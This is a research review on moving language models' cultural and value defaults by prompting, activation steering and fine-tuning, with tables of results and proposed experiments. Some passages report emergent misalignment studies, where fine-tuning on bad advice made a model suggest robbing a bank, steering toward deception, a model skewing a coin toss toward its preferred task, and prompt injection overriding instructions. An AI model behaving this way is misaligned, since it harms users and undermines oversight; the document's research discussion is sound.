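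Making a model more traditional or more secular is a broad goal, so steering is more useful for it than its overall ranking suggests. A steering vector is less likely to work for a specific goal, such as getting the model to mention a particular festival or use a particular form of address.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar division between general dispositions and specific characters. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and used GPT-4.1 to score the responses from 0 to 100 on how well they displayed each one.

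| Target | Prompted Llama | Steered Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the knowledge that makes up an identity. Responding as a typical Jordanian may require both the dispositions and the knowledge. A vector could make the model's answers more religious and more deferential to parents, but those answers might not draw on what else the model has learned about life in Amman.

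This evidence is fairly weak. The researchers steered only one layer, and the best layer may differ between a personality trait and a public figure. They also prompted GPT-4, but comparing it with a steered Llama can't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The table therefore uses their results for prompted Llama, although one caption in the paper labels that baseline Llama 2 70B. The researchers say in the methods section that they will compare steering with fine-tuning, but they report no results for fine-tuning.

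Steering also made responses much less relevant and coherent in this study. Relevance to the user's question averaged 44.0 out of 100 for the steered model and about 80 for the prompted ones, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. Both measures dropped sharply as steering strength increased. If the averages include settings that were far too strong, they overstate what a careful operator would lose.

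Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer an explanation for why steering often falls behind. They ran the same response through a model with and without an instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference is what the instruction did inside the model. It was large at some words and almost zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. They therefore trained a small function *λ* to set the strength at each position from the activations *h*:

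*h′* = *h* + *α* · *λ*(*h*) · *v*

Training *λ* and *v* to reproduce the effect of successful prompts produced a method that outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them. Some of steering's disadvantage therefore comes from applying the vector too crudely. But imitating a prompt won't help much where the prompt itself produces a stereotype.

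### When nothing names the culture

A prompt that names Turkey helps a Turkish user only if someone adds the name. The best measurements of how much this matters come from Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, who introduced the explicit–implicit gap. For Turkey, they calculate it as:

gap = P(local answer | "I live in Turkey" and an English question) − P(local answer | the question in Turkish)

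Each *P* is the probability that the model chooses the locally correct answer. Each question had two options, one of them usually American. Questions asked, for instance, which name was more likely to be the user's, which city the user probably lived in, or which alcoholic drink was most common locally. For the drink question in Turkish, the correct answer is rakı rather than whiskey.

The researchers tested seven models in English, French, Russian, Turkish and Bengali. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 points for Aya 8B, a multilingual model, in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 37 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 20 points with 70 billion. For Gemma 2, it was 35 points with 9 billion parameters and 22 points with 27 billion.

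Some of the gap may come from weaker comprehension of Turkish or Bengali, because the formula changes the language as well as the cue. GPT-4o also declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when the prompt gave no cultural context. Declining to guess where a stranger lives is reasonable.

Even a single culturally specific word placed before the question, such as the name of a local dish or currency, also narrowed the gap greatly for every model and language. A user who mentions lira or a neighbourhood in Istanbul may therefore get some of the benefit without saying "I live in Turkey".

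Veselovsky and colleagues then tried to replace the explicit cue with steering. They took the activations for questions with a cue such as "I live in Turkey", subtracted those for the same questions without it, and added the difference to Gemma 2 9B's activations as it generated an answer. They also tested whether steering toward a country requires that country's own vector, by using the average of the other four countries' vectors instead. The table shows the share of locally correct answers. Guessing would score about 50%.

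| Country | Language only | Other countries' vectors | The country's own vector | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.7% | 88.3% |
| France | 59.7% | 63.8% | 67.2% | 89.5% |
| Russia | 55.1% | 69.1% | 74.4% | 85.8% |
| Turkey | 56.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% | 91.3% |
| United States | 59.9% | 66.4% | 74.3% | 89.5% |

On average, a country's own vector closed 47% of the gap between using only the language and naming the country, while other countries' vectors closed 28%. By the usual logic of a wrong-country control, about 60% of the vector's effect would not be specific to the right country.

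Here, though, the other countries' vectors may do something useful. Veselovsky and colleagues suggest that they contain a general push toward whichever culture the prompt's language implies. In the last row, vectors from Bangladesh, France, Russia and Turkey made the answers to English questions more American, which doesn't fit the alternative explanation that the vectors only push the model away from American answers. The researchers also found a similar improvement when the options came from several cultures.

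Naming the country can make longer texts less varied. The researchers gave the models 24 prompts, mostly for stories and descriptions, and generated 30 responses to each. They measured how similar in meaning the responses to each prompt were, so a higher score means less variety. Naming the country raised the average similarity from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.301 to 0.332 for Llama 3.1 8B. The change for GPT-4o, from 0.317 to 0.324, was too small to be clear. In all five languages, steering Gemma produced more varied responses than naming the country did.

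The researchers also had GPT-4o compare pairs of responses and pick the more stereotypical one. Naming the country made the responses more stereotypical than using the language alone. Steering reduced this effect in every language except French, and GPT-4o judged the steered responses more faithful to the culture in every language except Turkish. Several of these differences are within the margin of error, and the researchers did not ask anyone from the five countries to read the texts. Many of the prompts had little to do with culture. If naming Turkey adds local detail to an explanation of photosynthesis, the problem may be the detail itself, whether or not it is stereotypical.

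These experiments concern names, cities and customs, which have right answers, and they don't include fine-tuning. Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran the most direct test of whether a shift in values remains without a cue in the prompt. On Llama, fine-tuning with a prompt that named no values achieved 63% of the improvement it achieved with a prompt that did. On Qwen, it achieved only 31%. Steering achieved 59% on Llama and 55% on Qwen. However, the system still used each person's profile as a cue to choose matching vectors or additional weights, so somebody had to know what the user valued.

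National fine-tuning is supposed to shift a model's values even when the prompt doesn't name a culture, but the Indian models that Agarwal and colleagues tested and the versions of Qwen3.5 27B tuned on Asian data give little evidence that it does. The training data may be partly responsible. If every example names a culture, as in CultureSPA, the model is trained only on how to answer when a culture is named. A ministry that wants to change the default would have to train on questions that don't name one, and the model would then give the same national answers to foreigners.

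Shifting a model's value defaults would matter in a fairly small share of conversations, though many in absolute terms. Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening messages from WildChat and found that 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a clear conflict between values. Their count leaves out conflicts that emerge later in a conversation or in other kinds of task.

The experiments in this section also tested single exchanges, so they don't measure whether a shift lasts through a long conversation or survives a competing instruction. Heyman and Vandeputte note that prompt injection, in which someone supplies text designed to override earlier instructions, can defeat a prompt, and that further fine-tuning for another purpose can undo the safeguards from earlier fine-tuning. National values might be lost just as easily when a company adapts a ministry's model for customer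 service.

### The methods side by side

The correlations in the table come from Poole and Jahanbakhsh and measure the match with individual Americans. Llama's is listed first, then Qwen's. By default, they were 0.13 for Llama and 0.10 for Qwen. The other figures come from different tests and can't be compared directly with the correlations.

| Method | Measured shift | Reach without a cue from the user | Side effects | Cost | Who controls it |
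|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a country | Closed 35% of GPT-4o's gap on the map and 10% of Llama 3 8B's on survey questions | Only if the operator adds the name | Less variety, more stereotypes | Almost none | The user or the operator |
| Prompt stating values | 0.37 and 0.54 | Only if the operator knows the relevant values | Slightly weaker reasoning | Survey data or a personal profile | The user or the operator |
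| Steering | 0.34 and 0.34; 47% of the gap between implied and named countries | Yes, while the vector is active | Shifts in other values, weaker reasoning | Paired texts, access to activations, a search for layers and strength | Whoever runs the model |
| Fine-tuning | 0.38 and 0.25 | Possible, but weak in released Indian models | Depends on the data; small loss in mathematics with CultureSPA | Training data, computing power and expertise | Whoever can train and distribute the weights |
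| Prompt and fine-tuning | 0.52 and 0.59 | Only the part due to fine-tuning, unless the operator adds the prompt | Weaker reasoning, though less so to human readers | Both of the above | The trainer sets the weights; the user or operator writes the prompt |

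## Whether equal shifts show that fine-tuning selects an existing character

When Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B, a prompt naming two values and fine-tuning on examples of those values moved the model's advice almost equally far toward a person's priorities, with correlations of 0.372 and 0.377. It is tempting to conclude that fine-tuning only made permanent what the prompt had brought out. Applied to countries, the argument would run as follows:

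1. A prompt and local fine-tuning move the same model about equally far toward a country's survey answers.
2. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the prompted answers come from something the model already contained.
3. Because the shifts are equal, the fine-tuned model answers as the prompted model does.
4. The model learned to answer this way in pretraining.
5. Fine-tuning produced the new answers by making this existing character more probable, rather than by building another one that gives similar answers.

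It follows that local fine-tuning mainly selects a character that the base model could already play.

There is little evidence for the opening claim. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's targets were individual Americans, and on Qwen 3 8B the prompt did far better than fine-tuning. Even if someone ran the experiment for Jordan and found equal shifts, the remaining claims would still need support. Two shifts of equal size can end in different places, as in the map example, where the remaining distance was 1.3 in both cases. And even if a model could already play a Jordanian, fine-tuning might have taught it the values afresh instead of using that ability.

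The phrase "already contained" also needs a narrower definition. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in the loosest sense a base model can produce any character. The selection account is informative only if it means that the character is easy to elicit, for example with a short prompt that doesn't give the answers.

Equal shifts support the selection account only to the extent that other causes would be less likely to produce them. If equal shifts had an 80% chance of occurring under the selection account and a 60% chance otherwise, observing them would raise the odds that the account is true by only a third.

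### Other causes of equal shifts

The two methods might produce equal shifts because the metric has a ceiling. Suppose 60% of a country's people agree with each statement in a survey and 40% disagree, but the model can give only one answer to each. The best it can do is always agree, which still leaves it 40 percentage points from the population. Fine-tuning might have taught the model the 60–40 split while the prompt brought out only which side was larger, and both would get the same score. Researchers can check for this by scoring the country's most common answers, which gives the best result single answers can achieve. If both methods fall well short of that, the ceiling doesn't explain the equal shifts.

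A general softening of the answers could also move both results by the same amount, without either method drawing on a national character. DISCA's gains with the wrong country's profile and the Indian models' shift toward both American and Indian opinion fit this explanation.

The prompt may also supply the facts itself. A prompt that lists a country's survey averages contains much of the same information as a training set made from that survey. Equal shifts would then show that the model can use this information equally well whether it reads it in the prompt or learns it in training, but they would be little evidence of what the model contained before fine-tuning.

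Another explanation is that the character existed before local fine-tuning but formed after pretraining. Nearly all of the prompting studies used instruction-tuned models, whose developers may have trained them on many requests to play a role. Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning can give one base model quite different stances, depending on the data. They studied only post-training and left separating its effects from those of pretraining to later work. If the ability to answer as a Jordanian comes from instruction tuning, local fine-tuning could still select it, but a ministry that chose its base model for the pretraining text would be using the wrong criterion.

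Finally, both shifts may be close to zero. If a prompt closes 3% of the gap and fine-tuning closes 5%, the shifts are similar, but there is little shift to explain. A statistical test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish equality either, because small experiments often miss real differences. Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, for example 5 percentage points of gap closure, and then show that the difference is smaller than that and that both shifts are clearly larger than zero.

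### When fine-tuning moves the model further

Even if fine-tuning clearly outperformed prompting, the selection account could still be true, because the prompt may have been a poor one. Researchers who tried only the country's name, for example, might conclude that fine-tuning had added something that one of Abels and colleagues' value personas would have brought out.

Fine-tuning can also be better than prompting at selecting a character. A prompt that names only "Jordan" leaves open whether the speaker is a student in Amman or a farmer near Irbid, whereas training on a thousand answers narrows this down. The Assistant's own values also interfere with the prompt, which may be why several models were better at predicting a country's answers than at giving them in character. Fine-tuning could remove this interference without teaching the model anything about Jordanians.

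A prompt that produces the character is evidence that it was already available, but a failed prompt is only weak evidence that it wasn't. If supporters of the selection account can always reply that a better prompt exists, no result can count against the account. A long enough prompt would always work, since it could contain every answer, so the account needs a limit on how much the prompt may supply.

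### Measuring the missing information

The formal version of the superficial alignment hypothesis provides such a limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task as a set of possible inputs and outputs, a probability for each input, and a function that scores the outputs. The complexity of a task *T* at performance level *δ* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program *P* that reaches that level:

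*C*(*T*, *δ*) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ *δ* }

For solving school mathematics problems with 90% accuracy, this program would presumably be very long, because it would have to understand English and plan a solution. But if the program can also use a trained model with weights *θ*, it might need only a few instructions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write this shorter length as *C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*). The difference is the amount of information that the model contains about the task:

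*I* = *C*(*T*, *δ*) − *C*(*T*, *δ* | *θ*)

According to the hypothesis, many useful tasks are complex on their own but simple for a program with access to a pretrained model.

No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and recorded how long each was and how well it did. Some contained a compressed prompt. Others contained the trained weights of a small adapter, or compressed training examples that the program used to fine-tune the model before answering. The researchers didn't count standard software libraries toward a program's length. Each recorded length is an upper bound on the shortest length needed for that performance, because a shorter program might do just as well.

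Some of the programs were very short. Without adaptation, the three pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, less than 600 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

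Of the three kinds of program, prompts gave modest gains for very little information, training examples did best at medium lengths, and adapters did best at the longest. So on these tasks, fine-tuning could outperform a prompt even though the pretrained model had already learned most of what it needed. This is another reason not to treat better results from fine-tuning as refuting the idea that it selects an existing character.

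Reaching a pretrained model's best performance took much more information. For Olmo 3 7B, it took about 5 million bits in mathematics and 25 million in following instructions. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, performance in mathematics levelled off only at about 6 gigabytes. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no improvement. Less information may have been needed partly because the post-training data included training material for both tests.

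Equal shifts are weaker evidence for the selection account when they are measured in an instruction-tuned model, because the account is about the base model. A one-line prompt contains very little information, so if it moves an instruction-tuned model most of the way to Jordan's answers, that model needed little more information to produce them. Before post-training, the base model might have needed a thousand times as much.

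Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not values. To extend their method to values, researchers would have to define the task, which is difficult because a survey question, unlike a mathematics problem, has a distribution of answers rather than one correct answer. The program could output a percentage for each option and be scored on how closely these match the country's real percentages. The target score should be one that people can reach, such as how well one half of the Jordanian sample matches the other half.

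The questions also can't come from a fixed list that the programmer has seen. A table of a country's answers to 250 four-option questions, rounded to whole percentages, takes only about 4,400 bits. That is as much information as the mathematics program for Olmo 3 32B, and the table would work without a language model. Matching a country on a fixed questionnaire is not a complex task, so the hypothesis doesn't apply to it. The task becomes complex when the test uses unseen questions, or open-ended ones about concrete situations.

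Researchers could then measure how many bits a base model needs to match Jordan's answers on unseen questions, and how many it needs to match those of the United States or Denmark. If the selection account is right, the number for Jordan should be small, though it might be larger than the number for the United States. They should also repeat the measurement on a model with random weights, to see how much of the saving in bits comes from pretraining. The length of a set of local training examples can be measured too, so researchers could compare prompts and fine-tuning using the same amount of information.

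### Prompted and unprompted values inside one model

Two methods that produce similar answers might still work differently inside the model. The closest evidence comes from *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, which compares the values a model expresses when prompted to with those it expresses unprompted. The researchers gave models about 26,000 real user queries, once without a system prompt and once with one that told the model to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten values, such as tradition or security. For each value, they computed two mean-difference vectors, one prompted and one unprompted, by comparing responses that expressed the value with responses that didn't.

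The two vectors for a value pointed partly in the same direction. To find out what each contributes on its own, the researchers removed the overlap. If *u* is the unprompted vector and *p* the prompted one, what remains of *u* is:

*u′* = *u* − ((*u* · *p*) / (*p* · *p*)) *p*

For example, if *p* were (3, 0) and *u* were (2, 1), removing the part of *u* that lies along *p* would leave (0, 1). Swapping the vectors gives the part of *p* that is perpendicular to *u*.

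They then steered Qwen 2.5 7B with each vector. The table shows how much the model's score for the target value rose, averaged over ten values and five languages.

| Vector | Questionnaire (six-point scale) | Open-ended answers (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |

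On the questionnaire, the prompted vector kept 73% of its effect with the overlap removed, but the unprompted vector kept only 27%. Vector length can't explain this difference, because removing the overlap shortens both vectors by the same proportion. In open-ended answers, each vector kept about half of its effect. A prompt therefore seems to have an extra effect that matters mostly when the model answers a questionnaire, which is how researchers have usually measured shifts toward a country.

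The shared part behaves much as a representation of values should. When the researchers plotted the shared directions for the ten values, related values lay close together, roughly as in Schwartz's circle. The differences between the prompted and unprompted vectors instead pointed in a similar direction for every value, and steering along that direction made models comply more with instructions in general. This also worked in base models, which suggests that instruction tuning is not the only source of the effect. The part specific to unprompted values made the wording of responses more varied.

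A prompt and a change in the model's default could both act on the same representation of tradition, which gives the selection account a plausible mechanism. But the prompt would also push the model to follow its instruction, so equal scores could hide a difference. A prompted model might give a traditional answer partly because it complies strongly with the instruction, while a fine-tuned model does so because its values have changed more.

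The study doesn't compare a model before and after local fine-tuning. Both conditions used the same instruction-tuned weights, and the unprompted values came from pretraining and post-training. To test whether fine-tuning selects an existing character, someone would have to extract the vectors from a model, fine-tune it on Jordanian answers, and check whether its activations had moved along the shared directions. The study also targeted single values, such as security, whereas a country's values are a particular combination of all ten.

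### Fine-tuning through existing characters

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) examined a model before and after fine-tuning, though they studied misbehaviour rather than culture. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance. The misbehaviour spread beyond that field, as it does after training on insecure code. For example, after training on incorrect advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

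To find out what had changed, they trained a sparse autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, since they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. They picked the 1,000 of its 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, then added each to the original model's activations to see which caused misbehaviour.

The most influential feature normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their malice. Wang and colleagues think this is plausibly because pretraining teaches a model many characters, including bad ones. Raising the probability of a bad character makes the bad advice in the fine-tuning data easier to predict, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

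Two further results support this. The misbehaviour also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer and no example to copy. A score conveys very little information, so it is hard to see how it could have built a whole character from nothing. The change was also easy to reverse, as training on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misbehaviour that insecure code had caused.

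However, the method was better suited to finding existing characters than new ones. An autoencoder trained on pretraining data represents a fine-tuned model in terms of features from pretraining, so anything new may not show up clearly. Wang and colleagues note that they expected a short fine-tuning run to leave the model's representations mostly unchanged, and that longer training might require other tools. The single-character picture is also too simple, because different training sets strengthened different mixtures of features, and no fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour matched that of any one feature. Training on Jordanian answers might likewise strengthen a mixture of features, such as those for devout, older and formal speakers, without activating anything specific to Jordan.

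In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, training examples act as evidence about the Assistant's character. For examples with inputs *x* and outputs *y*, the updating follows Bayes' rule:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(*y*₁ | *x*₁, character) × P(*y*₂ | *x*₂, character) × …

Suppose a traditional character starts with a probability of 5% and a secular one with 95%, and the traditional character is four times as likely as the secular one to give each training answer. After three examples, the probability of the traditional character rises to 77%.

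One of the experiments they cite involves something fairly close to culture. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. The bird names contain no information about states, so the model must have connected the two through what it had learned about the period.

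Marks and colleagues also draw on work by Chen and colleagues, who found directions in activations for traits such as sycophancy. System prompts, examples in the prompt and training data all shifted the traits along the same directions. Lu and colleagues found a direction, already present in the base models, that separates the Assistant from other characters. These findings are the most direct support for the claim that prompts and training can work through the same representations, but they concern personality traits and the Assistant's identity, not national values.

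Marks and colleagues caution that representations left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would find them disproportionately often. The persona selection model also doesn't rule out new abilities. No character in the pretraining text knows the format that Anthropic's models use to operate external tools, and Marks and colleagues interpret training on this format as teaching the model that the Assistant knows it. By the same reasoning, they could say that a model that acquired new opinions from Jordanian data had learned what the Assistant thinks. The persona selection model could therefore be right even if local fine-tuning adds a good deal to what the model learned in pretraining.

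### Whether fine-tuning changes the policy itself

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, objects to the idea that post-training is a removable layer over a neutral model. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, and so produces "a different policy rather than a pristine core plus a mask", where a policy is the rule that determines how probable each output is for a given input. Lin's main example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model that avoids some political subjects, partly because of filters in the official app and partly because of its weights. Outside groups have removed many of the refusals by further training the model or editing its weights, while largely preserving its other abilities.

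Lin offers a conceptual argument and no experiment, and most of the argument is compatible with the selection account. Fine-tuning that makes a Jordanian character more probable changes the weights and produces a different policy. The selection account doesn't require a neutral core either, since a base model can contain many characters with opinions and no neutral one. The disagreement is about the simplest way to describe the change. The selection account captures something real if a short statement such as "the speaker is now Jordanian" predicts how the model will behave in new situations, but Lin's description is better if the model has changed in ways that no such statement predicts.

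Measurements of where fine-tuning changes a model don't settle whether it selects an existing character. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions layer by layer. One measure equals 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. In the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, it stayed above 0.98 through most of the network and fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The weights also changed most near the end. The tuned model seems to represent the world much as the base model did and to differ mainly in how it chooses words, as the selection account would suggest.

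Zhao and colleagues interpret their results differently, arguing that fine-tuning encodes new information by the same process as pretraining, only with less data, and that it overwrites older features in the last layers. They didn't measure values, but they found that updating only the middle layers led to 37.5% of school mathematics problems being solved, compared with 28% for standard LoRA. So the layers that normally change least may be the best place to teach a model something, and a small change is not necessarily superficial.

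An experiment by Marks and colleagues is harder to explain if post-training only determines who the Assistant is. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it avoids, and had the model continue the user's text. The model wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%, so post-training had changed the model's predictions about a coin toss in the user's message.

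Bhatia and colleagues' results are also a problem for the strict view that training examples act only as evidence about a character. On that view, the same examples should point to the same character whichever algorithm is used. The researchers trained models on one set of preference data with three algorithms. DPO reduced neutral answers about immigration by 12 percentage points and increased opposition by 10, while SimPO reduced neutral answers by 17 points and increased support by 18. They call the changes from this dataset small, but they also found that the algorithm mattered when they used synthetic data whose preferred and rejected answers clearly differed in values.

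This is less of a problem for the looser view. Preference algorithms also learn from rejected answers, and each uses them differently, so one could say that each extracts different evidence from the same data. But then the data alone don't determine which character fine-tuning selects, and if a ministry published its training set, readers couldn't tell from it what values to expect from the model.

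### Tests that would separate the accounts

A better experiment would fine-tune a base model on one country's answers, with no other post-training. Researchers would then compare the fine-tuned model with the original base model under a good prompt. Base models continue documents, so the prompt could be the start of an interview with a woman from Amman or a partly completed questionnaire. The researchers should choose the prompt's wording using one set of questions and test it on another, and keep the prompt too short to contain the answers.

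| Test | Expected if fine-tuning selects | Expected if fine-tuning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the base model | It comes close to the fine-tuned model | It falls clearly short, even with the best short prompts |
| Train on some values and test on others | The other answers move toward the base model's picture of the country, including its mistakes | The other answers stay put, or come closer to the real ones than that picture does |
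| Train on an invented country with scrambled answers | It takes more data than a real country | It takes about as much data as a real country |
| Compare answers question by question | The prompted model predicts where the fine-tuned model changes most | The prompted model predicts this poorly |

The test on other values should be especially informative where the model's idea of a Japanese person is wrong. Where that idea is accurate, a model that plays it will agree with a model that has learned from Japanese respondents. The two should differ on what Hofstede called masculinity, because real Japanese respondents score very high on it and prompted models gave Japan a low score. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on Japanese answers to unrelated questions. If its masculinity score rises toward the real one, the training has taught it something the existing character lacked. If the score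 stays low, that is weaker evidence for selection, because the training might not have affected this dimension whichever account is right.

Both shifts may consist mostly of softening, so the prompt and the fine-tuning each need an ordinary wrong-country control first. The test is then whether the two shifts are still equal after subtracting the shift each method produces with the wrong country.

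Researchers could go further by training the model on a scrambled country, taking each question's answers from a different, randomly chosen country so that the combination matches no real population. A model that selects among existing characters should have trouble with this because none of them fits, whereas one that simply learns the answers it receives should learn these about as well as a real country's. Researchers would need to test the model on new wordings of the training questions to distinguish learning opinions from memorising text.

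The wording of the training prompts could also determine the result. Training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, but not when the prompts explicitly request insecure code, according to studies that Marks and colleagues cite. They argue that writing insecure code on request is no evidence of bad character. Jordanian answers to prompts that say "answer as a Jordanian" would likewise be evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions. Such training might leave the default unchanged, which may have happened with CultureSPA, whose training examples all named a culture. A test of whether fine-tuning selects an existing character should therefore use training questions that don't name the country.

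### One item worked through

Comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned one requires a measure of how well one predicts the other. In an invented example, a question has a secular and a traditional answer. The original model gives these answers probabilities of 80% and 20% by default, and 40% and 60% with a prompt. The fine-tuned model gives them 30% and 70%.

By Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is in units called nats when the logarithms are natural, the default predicts the fine-tuned model poorly:

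0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) = 0.583 nats

The prompted model predicts it much better:

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.022 nats

The share of the change that the prompt recovers is:

1 − 0.022/0.583 = 96%

This percentage depends heavily on the measure, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that the prompt and fine-tuning did the same thing. Fine-tuning moved the traditional answer by 50 percentage points and the prompt moved it by 40, so by that measure the prompt recovered only 80% of the shift. The divergence gives a higher figure because it shrinks roughly with the square of the remaining difference.

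Other predictions of the fine-tuned model do almost as well. Suppose a prompt naming the wrong country gives 45% and 55%.

| Prediction | Secular / traditional | Divergence from the fine-tuned model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 80 / 20 | 0.583 | 0% |
| Even split | 50 / 50 | 0.082 | 86% |
| Wrong country named | 45 / 55 | 0.047 | 92% |
| Right country named | 40 / 60 | 0.022 | 96% |

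An even split, which contains no information about any country, recovers 86%. Only about four points depend on naming the right country. If the country's real answers were 35% and 65%, the prompted and fine-tuned models would each miss them by 5 points, in opposite directions. The two methods would then be equal when measured by gap closure.

The item would show that a prompt can bring the original weights close to the fine-tuned answer on this question. It wouldn't show that both methods work through the same representations, or that the fine-tuned model would still resemble the prompted one on a question about trust in courts. To test that resemblance, researchers would need several hundred questions not used in training. As with gap closure, they should combine the divergences before calculating the ratio. A second fine-tuning run with a different random seed would show how well any prediction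 could do. If the prompted model was instruction-tuned, even a recovery far above the wrong-country figure would not show whether the character came from pretraining.
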